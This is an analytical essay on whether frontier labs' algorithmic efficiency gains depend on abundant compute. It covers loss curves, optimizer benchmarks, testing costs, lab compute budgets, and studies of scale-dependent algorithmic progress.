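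The LessWrong user gw (2026) gave a more specific account in *gw's Shortform*, based on public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research together, and then used computing capacity that had been growing in the meantime. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

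If gw is right, the slope since February 2026 is a poor measure of how fast OpenAI makes discoveries, and an average over the whole period would be better. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and by November 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. The loss therefore fell by roughly 0.04 a year, which is twice the early rate and a quarter of the late one. The backlog would also help explain why the capabilities of OpenAI's models rose more evenly than the curve suggests, since reinforcement learning was improving the models during the years when pretraining barely improved.

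#### Possible distortions in the curve

Part of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The newsletter thezvi reports a concern that the curve may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text contains.

Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens, and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 900. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file exactly as well has the same total loss, but its average is 900 / 950, or about 0.95, which makes it look worse.

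The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, and larger vocabularies usually produce fewer tokens. Without a correction for this, the figures would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early decline look too slow and the 2026 acceleration too sharp by comparison. The tokenizer change would not cause the 2026 fall itself, as long as the later models share a tokenizer.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested that companies report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the original text, so the number of tokens no longer matters:

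bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

In the example, both models have the same total loss on the same file, so they get the same score. The companies would still need to agree on a test text.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes OpenAI's admission that the held-out dataset is small. On a small test set, a few unusual files can noticeably change the average. The choice of code also matters, because a lab that adds more code to its training data can lower its loss on code without a similar improvement elsewhere. OpenAI chose code because its researchers rely most on that measurement.

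One independent result makes a pure artefact less likely. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested the base version of its MAI-2 model on the same data with the same tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second company has reached a loss far below GPT-4's on this test. The result can't be used to judge efficiency because it came without a figure for training compute.

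#### From loss to compute

Even with a perfectly measured loss curve, converting a fall in loss into a compute-efficiency gain (a multiple of effective compute) requires knowing the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know this floor.

Under the scaling law L(C) = E + (K / C)ᵃ, the same two loss measurements can imply very different amounts of progress, depending on the floor E. Suppose a is again 0.1, purely as an illustration, and loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76. With a floor of 0.5, the reducible part of the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.26, so effective compute must have grown by a factor of (0.40 / 0.26)¹⁰, or about 74. With a floor of 0.3, the factor is (0.60 / 0.46)¹⁰, or about 14, roughly a fifth as large. To isolate the algorithmic gain, one would then have to divide by the growth in actual training compute, which OpenAI also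 does not disclose.

Outsiders have tried to estimate the gain anyway. Nesov, in the thread begun by backslashN, uses an estimate of about 3x for new pretraining methods that became available in 2026, and thinks the loss of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that it benefited from them. This is an informed guess, but it shows that someone who follows the field closely can read the new curves without concluding that efficiency rose tenfold or more in a single year.

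### Google's savings in training and in use

Google DeepMind's best-documented savings come from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini language models to improve computer programs. It works in a loop:

1. Gemini models propose changes to a program. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better suggestions.
2. Automatic evaluators run each new version and score it, for example by its speed.
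3. A database stores the versions, and an evolutionary algorithm selects some of them for the next round of prompts.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, published in May 2025, listed several savings within the company. The table also includes the fall in energy use that Google reported three months later.

| Reported saving | Where it applies | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute | Scheduling of jobs in data centres | More usable capacity for every kind of work |
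| 1% of Gemini's training time | Matrix multiplication | Training |
| Up to 32.5% higher speed | FlashAttention, a step in Transformer models | Training or inference |
| 33-fold fall in energy | Median text prompt in the Gemini app | Inference |

A large improvement in one component can save little overall. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made a kernel (a small program that performs one operation on the chip) 23% faster but cut training time by only 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that.

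Like other chip-specific engineering, the faster kernel saves time and money but hardly any FLOP, so its compute-efficiency gain is close to zero.

Scheduling has even less to do with learning algorithms. AlphaEvolve wrote a simple rule that helps Google's data centres fit jobs onto machines with less waste, and Google had used it for over a year by May 2025. The 0.7% of computing capacity it recovers could go to training, search or video. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips, but Google DeepMind gave no figure for the improvement.

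In May 2026 Google DeepMind published results from AlphaEvolve's first year. They covered DNA analysis, power grids, natural disaster forecasting, logistics and Google's own infrastructure, according to Hong, a reporter for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday. The most prominent result was a 30% cut in errors when detecting DNA variants, which does not affect the cost of training language models.

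#### Energy per Gemini prompt

Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that the energy needed to answer a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months while the answers got better, and that the associated carbon emissions fell 44-fold. By August 2025 the median prompt used about 0.24 watt-hours. That is less energy than watching television for nine seconds uses, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

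Mytton explains in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the 33x figure combines a 23x gain from improvements to the models with a 1.4x gain from better use of the hardware. These rounded factors multiply to about 32x, and the unrounded ones to 33x. The additional fall in emissions comes from cleaner electricity. Google did not say exactly which models it compared.

The 33-fold fall is impressive, but it reflects only inference efficiency, so it is not evidence that Google could train the next Gemini with a thirty-third of the compute. A developer can achieve much of such a gain by giving most users a smaller model, and if that model learned from a larger one, the total compute used for training may have gone up. The figure is also a median, so half of all prompts used more energy, some perhaps far more. A company can lower its median by reducing the energy used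 for easy requests, even if its hardest requests use as much as before. Axios notes that the analysis leaves out requests for images and video.

### Price cuts as evidence

Price cuts are even weaker evidence. A company can lower the price of a small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 even if the model was expensive to train. Customers pay for tokens, and the cost of producing a token depends mainly on the model's size and how well the company uses its chips. Training is a one-off expense that the company can recover slowly, recover from other products, or have its investors cover.

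In late 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks at a fifth of the price. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had also trained a Claude 3.5 Opus, which it did not release but used to write training data for Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers. If so, Sonnet's price reflected what it cost to run, and customers could not infer anything from it about the larger model used in Sonnet's training.

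A model's price is only loosely connected to the compute used to train it, as Nesov's estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 models show. He first estimated that training took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by asking what model size would give Anthropic a plausible profit margin. After McCandlish's statement, he halved his estimate of the number of chips used in training. To keep the margin plausible at the same price, he now assumed that Anthropic used its chips less efficiently when serving customers and that the models used about 450 billion parameters per token instead of 650 billion.

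### Why labs keep reporting savings

Labs would keep reporting efficiency gains even if abundant compute did nothing to help them search for new methods. One reason is the size of their compute bills. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's findings. If a lab spends $1 billion a year on compute, a 1% saving is worth $10 million, so a project that costs $20 million in salaries to achieve it would lose money. After two years of fourfold growth, the same percentage saving would be worth $160 million, eight times the project's cost.

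A large bill therefore gives a lab reason to pursue savings that a smaller company would sensibly ignore, but finding those savings does not necessarily need much compute. An engineer can check whether a kernel is faster just by running and timing it. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which suggests that skilled labour had been the limiting factor. Improvements in how efficiently a model learns are harder to test, and a big budget for experiments may matter much more for them.

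Efficiency gains also accumulate from one generation of models to the next. Twenty improvements of 3% each multiply to 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8x. A lab that keeps its old methods and adds new ones can report record efficiency with every release, even if it discovers things no faster than before. It must keep track of what worked and find new ideas, but repeated records are not evidence that it runs more or larger experiments than before.

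Companies also choose what to publish, so the public may hear about some of a lab's successful ideas and none of its failures. McCandlish acknowledged that releasing Anthropic's figures has a competitive downside, and Pachocki wrote much the same about OpenAI's. Both released the figures to make an argument about how to govern AI. Legal considerations also affect publication. thezvi had expected Anthropic to wait until mid-December, when a quiet period following its stock market listing was due to end.

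This selection favours successes over failures, but it probably also hides the most valuable successes, because competitors would most like to copy those. The number of announcements in a year is therefore a bad measure of how many savings the labs found. The effect would be the same whether the hundred ideas took a thousand chips to test or a million.

Labs also have a commercial motive to report efficiency gains. A model that takes less compute to run can be faster, cheaper or more profitable, and customers notice speed and price directly. AlphaEvolve is itself a product, and Google Cloud repeats the figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1% when it presents the system to business customers. This motive helps to explain why so many of the published gains concern inference or engineering, since customers have little reason to care how many FLOP a model took to train.

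Only one explanation for the reports requires abundant compute in the search for efficiency gains: a lab with more chips can test more ideas, or test them at larger scale, and so finds more that work. The strength of that explanation depends on how much compute a lab needs to tell a good idea from a bad one before using it in a full training run.

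## How a lab tests efficiency ideas and what the tests cost

An idea for saving compute goes through many training runs before it reaches a released model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of work inside the company, describes how researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. The leading labs seldom publish these tests, but university researchers have published similar ones in detail at smaller scale.

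### From a small run to the final one

One idea that researchers have tested this way is a new optimizer, the rule by which the training program adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. Until recently the standard choice was AdamW, which changes each parameter w as follows:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − η λ w

Here m is a running average of the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to w, and v is a running average of the gradient's square. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and the weight decay λ pulls the parameter w towards zero. Developers choose η, λ and several other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts.

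The optimizer AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon, a newer one, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. Earlier papers had reported that Muon trained models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim and those for nine other rivals to AdamW.

The researchers' smallest model had 130 million parameters. They trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio, which roughly minimises the loss for a given amount of compute. Each run used 2.6 billion tokens and about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second can do in an hour and a half. At the end of each run they measured the loss on held-out web text. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any new value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did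 this for every optimizer, including AdamW.

The team then moved on to models of 300 and 520 million parameters and up to eight times as much data per parameter. Repeating the whole search at these sizes would have taken too much compute, so they mostly retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale. For Muon, this was just the learning rate.

To turn a difference in loss into a saving, they fitted a curve to the AdamW runs at each model size:

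L(D) = αD⁻ᴮ + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted constants. Suppose Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion. Muon's speedup is 13 / 10, or 1.3x. Because the model is the same size in both cases, this is also the compute-efficiency gain, apart from the extra arithmetic in each Muon step, which a good implementation keeps under 10%.

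For the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the researchers predicted the best hyperparameters from the smaller runs instead of searching for them. They checked the prediction with one full search for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. The longest run at this size trained on 193 billion tokens and used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, 700 times as much compute as the smallest run.

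By then Muon had lost most of its advantage. The best optimizers had a speedup of up to 1.4x over AdamW at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion, a gain that an overhead near 10% would cancel. The larger Muon model was also no better on a set of question-answering benchmarks, averaging 67.0% against 67.2% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that a 7-billion-parameter Muon model trained at the Chinchilla ratio would have a slightly higher loss than its AdamW counterpart.

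They did not test that prediction, and at least one developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has bet against it by training a bigger model, Kimi K2, with a variant of Muon.

A frontier lab's final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still be about 70,000 times larger than the largest run in the study. The lab would normally scale up in stages, with perhaps a few runs of 10²³ FLOP and one or two of 10²⁴ or more. Epoch AI calls these derisking runs. In them, the lab tests the idea together with the other changes it plans to make. It compares each run's loss with the value predicted from smaller runs, and a loss well above the prediction suggests a bug, a badly chosen hyperparameter or a method that has stopped working.

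In the final run, the lab can still check the loss against its prediction. But it can't directly measure how much the new optimizer saved unless it trains a second model of the same size with AdamW, which would double the training cost.

### Why ideas fail

Most published ideas don't survive careful testing. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in the same code with the same training recipe, using a model of about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the differences between repeated runs. The researchers suspected that many gains depended on details of the inventors' original code.

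*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 changes proposed since then. Most of them still failed to help in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The paper also checked ten methods at 3 billion.

These ideas failed in models far smaller than those of the leading labs, so it doesn't take a frontier lab's computing capacity to reject them. People often cite such results as evidence that ideas fail at scale, but the studies are much stronger evidence that most ideas are bad than that only very large tests can identify the bad ones.

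#### Noise

Two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses, because each starts from different random numbers and may see the data in a different order. A lab can estimate this noise by training several models with the old method. If the reducible loss is 1.0 and the exponent a in the scaling law is again 0.1, a difference of 0.003 in loss is equivalent to about 3% of training compute, since (1 / 0.997)¹⁰ is 1.03. If chance alone can change the loss by that much, a single run cannot reliably detect a 3% improvement.

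Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error only by the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain a third as large takes nine times as many runs. A lab with plenty of compute can therefore find small gains that a lab with less would miss, even if both have the same ideas.

Noise matters more when most ideas are bad. Suppose a lab tests 200 ideas, of which ten work. Eight of those ten pass the test, but 5% of the other 190 pass by luck. About 18 ideas then pass, and more than half of them don't work. The lab needs a second round of tests to find the ones that do, even though its first test was fairly accurate.

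#### Untuned baselines

A new method looks better than it is if its inventor tuned it carefully but ran the old method with settings copied from elsewhere. Wen and colleagues found that several optimizer papers had used the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe for their AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as many of those reported for new optimizers.

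Comparing two methods with the same settings can still be unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

A less obvious mistake affected Sophia, an optimizer with a reported speedup of 2x. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. When Wen and colleagues tested Sophia with properly shuffled text, it had no significant advantage in models below 500 million parameters.

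A lab that stops its test runs early to save compute may also choose the method that would have done worse in a full run. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and the loss curves of two optimizers may cross several times as the rate falls.

#### Clashes with other changes

Two changes that each help on their own may provide some of the same benefit. Muon and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, both use Nesterov momentum, a way of anticipating the next step. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was still about 1.1x as fast as AdamW but not significantly faster than NAdamW. A lab that had already switched to NAdamW would have gained almost nothing by adopting Muon.

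Testing for such clashes takes a lot of compute because each added change doubles the number of possible recipes. Ten candidate changes give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Researchers usually train the full recipe once instead, then retrain it with each change removed in turn, which takes 11 runs. This shows which changes add nothing to the full recipe, but it can miss the value of two changes that provide the same benefit, because removing only one of them has little effect.

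The hardware available for a test can also determine which method performs best. Semenov and colleagues compared optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues and found that AdEMAMix and Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the number of tokens per batch explains most of the disagreement. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens on hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight H100s, and their most thorough tests used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer. Small batches make the gradient noisier, which favours optimizers designed to average out noise. A lab with little hardware might therefore choose a method that suits its own chips but is wrong for a large cluster.

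#### Gains that change with size and data

Tests on small models alone would have overstated Muon's advantage, which shrank as models grew. At a fixed model size, however, the speedup from matrix-based optimizers such as Muon increased with the amount of training data, so more compute did not always reduce the gain. Muon was the best of these optimizers at ordinary data budgets, but Soap and Kron overtook it when models were trained on about 160 tokens per parameter.

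Many developers train small models on that much data or more. If they test at the Chinchilla ratio, they could therefore choose the wrong optimizer even if the test model has the right number of parameters. To catch this, a lab must vary both size and data, which takes more runs.

Finally, a method can lower the loss without making the model more useful. The 2026 study of Transformer modifications found this mainly in changes to the output of the attention step, where the model combines information from different parts of a text. It recommends testing such changes on actual tasks, measuring noise with repeated runs, and checking that results hold at more than one model size. Each of these steps makes a test more reliable but requires more compute.

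### What a test costs

Suppose a final run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most Claude models released in 2026 used. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the run needs about 69 million chip-hours. The table compares this run with smaller ones. The first three are the sizes Wen and colleagues used, with FLOP calculated by the six-FLOP rule, and the next two are examples of what a lab might choose.

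| Run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Runs that cost as much as the final one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million parameters, 2.6 billion tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 | 50 million |
| 520 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 22 | 3 million |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 193 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 970 | 72,000 |
| 0.1% of the final run | 10²³ | 69,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% of the final run | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | 50 |
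| Final run | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 1 |

A test that uses 0.1% of the final run's compute occupies a thousand chips for about three days. One such test is a minor expense for a large company, but 500 of them cost half as much as the final run. If each idea needs ten runs, for tuning and for repeats to avoid false results, testing 500 ideas costs five times as much as training the released model.

Labs can use less compute by screening ideas on small models first. For example, a lab could test each of 500 ideas in 20 runs of 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP each, then test the best 50 with 0.1% of the final run's compute each, and the best five with 2% each. The three rounds would use about 14%, 5% and 10% of the final run's compute, or 29% altogether. But this plan discards any idea that helps only large models.

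A lab can quickly recover the compute it uses for testing. If 500 tests produced only twenty improvements of 3% each, the lab could reach the same performance with about 45% less compute. If the tests used half as much compute as a final run, the first final run with these improvements would save nearly that much. The lab could also keep most of the improvements for its next model.

However, the same calculation applies to a smaller lab. A lab with a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP can test ideas at 0.1% of that, or 10²² FLOP, and 500 tests again use half as much compute as the final run. If tests only need to be a certain fraction of the final run, a smaller lab can run as many tests as a larger one with the same share of its compute. Abundant compute helps a lab search for efficiency gains only if the lab runs more tests for each final run, or if its larger tests reveal things that smaller ones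 cannot.

The largest labs can probably run more tests per final run. A million chips could in principle supply the 69 million chip-hours in about three days. No developer would devote every chip to one run, but the figure suggests how much capacity is left over. In a year, those chips could perform about 126 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of this went to serving customers and the lab trained ten models at 10²⁶ FLOP each, enough would remain for 53 more runs of that size, or 53,000 tests that each use 0.1% as much compute.

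A lab with ten thousand chips would need 29 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so half its annual capacity would cover about six such runs. If it used two of those runs to train models, the remaining compute would cover roughly 4,300 tests at 0.1% of a full run, each a tenth the size of the larger lab's tests. If the lab had only a few dozen researchers, they could hardly come up with enough good ideas to use all those tests, and the supply of ideas or people may then matter more than the chips.

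### How labs divide their compute

Final training runs use a small part of the research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to figures from both companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other research.

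Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on experiments by taking the company's reported total compute expenses and subtracting the estimated cost of the final run for each model it released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. The remainder also includes spending on synthetic data and on models that OpenAI trained but never released, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it went to testing efficiency ideas. Even if only a fifth did, OpenAI would have spent $900 million on such tests, almost twice as much as on its final runs.

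Experiments may have taken an even larger share of compute in 2025. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took more once experiments are included, because OpenAI's research compute budget was growing from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. If so, OpenAI spent more on research and then needed less compute for the final run, as we'd expect if experiments produce savings. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and GPT-5 also relied more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

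Anthropic's stock market filing covers a more recent period. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to work out the following split, in which the figures for free access and research are estimates:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion |
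| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The share for training, research and internal use therefore grew from about half to two thirds. If a chip-hour costs $2, a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 2.3% of the $5.93 billion. Ten such runs in six months would have cost less than a quarter of the total. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip at prices it doesn't disclose, and its largest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but final runs are still unlikely to be the main expense.

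The rest includes Claude's own work inside the company as well as experiments. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Agents that write software or review documents use compute without testing any training method.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of its research compute went to safety work during a sample week in July. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The company called these estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and it counted compute as capability work if that compute served safety and capability equally.

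These percentages divide research by purpose. Efficiency experiments and final training runs would normally both fall into the other 94%, so the percentages don't show how much compute Anthropic uses to search for savings. But safety research's share is probably too small to explain the large gap between the cost of final runs and the total.

Anthropic also shows that a lab can spend heavily on compute and still not have enough. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the entire first half. Yet Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Its experiments therefore use chips that could have served customers.

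#### How many experiments researchers run

OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. In September 2026, it reported that the number had risen through the year and reached a record in August, without giving absolute counts. OpenAI linked the rise to its researchers' growing use of coding agents, but noted that its available compute had also increased a great deal.

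A lab can run more experiments without using more compute. A researcher who replaces one large test with ten tests a tenth of the size runs ten times as many tests on the same compute. The increase is also what one would expect if labour had been the constraint and agents relieved it. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported a survey in which the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. Researchers evidently valued the agents highly, even if keeping them meant running fewer or smaller experiments.

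An incident in August 2026 is a better sign that OpenAI has plenty of uses for its chips. The company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

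That is consistent with the backlogs researchers describe in interviews. But filling idle chips is easy, and OpenAI did not report whether the substitute experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

### The compute behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether successful efficiency ideas took abundant compute to find. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. He left out even famous methods if developers had not put them into practice.

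For each innovation, he estimated two quantities from the paper that introduced it. The first was the total FLOP of the paper's experiments, including those in which researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The second was hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform.

Some ideas need many chips but very little training. ZeRO, a method for splitting the data structures used in training across chips, required negligible FLOP but hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. It doesn't change the mathematical results of training, so its inventors only had to show that it ran properly on a large system. Nine of the 36 innovations required negligible FLOP.

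Many of the others took little compute. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one modern chip could perform in 28 hours. The experiments for AdamW took less than half as much.

Barnett then asked how many innovations would have remained possible under a legal limit on compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. These caps are extremely strict, and his method overstates the damage they would do, because it counts an innovation as lost if its inventors used more than the cap, even if they could have managed with smaller experiments or run their chips for longer.

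This is substantial evidence against a strong version of the argument from compute. About half of the methods used in two of the best open models took no more resources to develop than a university department or small company could afford. The developers did not need a large cluster to find the ideas or to collect enough evidence to convince other researchers.

Barnett counted published experiments, so the most obvious omission is failed ideas, which inventors rarely publish. Suppose only one idea in 25 works and each failure takes as much compute as a success. The search behind a Transformer-sized innovation would then have taken 10²¹ FLOP, still only about 700 chip-hours, instead of 4 × 10¹⁹. Even a high failure rate therefore does not make abundant compute necessary for the innovations that need the least compute. But for an idea that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to test, the same failure rate gives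 a total of 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of a large final run.

Barnett's totals also exclude most of the compute used later to prove an idea at scale, such as the compute DeepSeek and Meta used to decide which of many published methods to trust in an expensive run. The first paper on a method may use small models, while the developers who adopt it run the larger tests. So his study is better evidence about how much compute it takes to find an idea than about how much it takes to show that the idea works in a frontier model.

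The sample also omits anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind kept secret, as well as reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Closed labs may mainly discover ideas that take a lot of compute to find, since anyone can find and publish the others, but nobody outside those companies can check this.

Among innovations that needed more than negligible FLOP, the compute used also rose by about 2.5x a year, much faster than the 1.3x annual improvement in computing performance per dollar. If this continued, the median compute would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether they need to or not, and Barnett found that hardware and compute use rose together. The trend therefore reflects the hardware researchers had available as well as the compute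 their ideas required.

A count of innovations also doesn't measure how much compute each one saves. The Transformer and a minor change to a model's layers each count as one of the 36, so the half that Barnett's caps would have allowed could account for most of the total efficiency gain or very little of it.

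## Efficiency gains that grow with training compute

Some methods save the same fraction of compute in every training run, while others save a larger fraction as runs get larger. If most efficiency gains come from the second kind, a lab with little compute misses much of their value even if it knows every method. Whether such a lab could have discovered the methods itself is a separate question.

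### Why a gain can depend on scale

Suppose the reducible part of a model's loss is A₁ · C^(−a₁) under an old method and A₂ · C^(−a₂) under a new one, where C is training compute. A₁ and A₂ set the heights of the two curves, and a₁ and a₂ set how steeply they fall.

A run that uses the new method with compute C ends at a reducible loss of A₂ · C^(−a₂). To match it, the old method needs an amount of compute C′ such that

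A₁ · C′^(−a₁) = A₂ · C^(−a₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-efficiency gain:

gain(C) = C′ / C = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/a₁) · C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and even a slight difference in steepness has a large effect over a wide range of compute. With a₁ = 0.10 and a₂ = 0.11, the gain grows as C^0.1, so a method that gives a 2x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP would give an 8x gain at 10²⁶. If the new curve is flatter, the gain shrinks as compute grows, and above some amount of compute the old method is better.

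### Rebuilding the historical gain from its parts

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they swapped one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-efficiency gain |
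|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positional embeddings | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions used inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

Combined, these changes gave smaller gains than multiplying their separate gains would predict. The team also built a "Retro Transformer" with four components in roughly their 2017 versions. Based on the separate tests, a modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain was 1.33x. From an LSTM, which processes text one token at a time, to a modern Transformer, the gain was 7.9x instead of the predicted 21.7x.

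Some changes are hard to test in tiny models, so the team used published estimates for them. They allowed at most 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 1.68x for better tokenizers, and at most 3x for better data. Multiplied together, these come to about 10x. All the changes combined therefore explain less than 100x in small models, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

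To look for the rest of the efficiency gains, the researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million and 20.5 million parameters respectively, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The curves for the Retro and modern Transformers were nearly parallel, as were those for AdamW and SGD.

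Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* lists results from the paper's first version by training compute. The gain was about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28x at 10¹⁷. Two points are enough to determine the exponent in the formula:

a₂/a₁ − 1 = log₁₀(28 / 6) / 2 ≈ 0.3345

gain(C) ≈ 6 · (C / 10¹⁵)^0.3345

Each tenfold increase in compute thus slightly more than doubles the gain. The smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train in 2017, and the formula gives a gain of 90x for that amount. The paper's first version gives 91x for 2017 compute levels, and its latest revision gives 77x. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the first version's figure for notable models of 2023, the formula gives 1,400x, compared with about 2,700x in the first version and 1,300x in the revision.

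This agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent, since all the numbers come from the same kind of experiment. Machine translation offers a more independent check. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the smaller original Transformer did at least as well as a system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of 23x. The larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, matched a system trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a gain of 52x. The formula predicts gains of 90x and 170x, three to four times larger than those measured, though the comparison is loose because the rival systems were not plain LSTMs.

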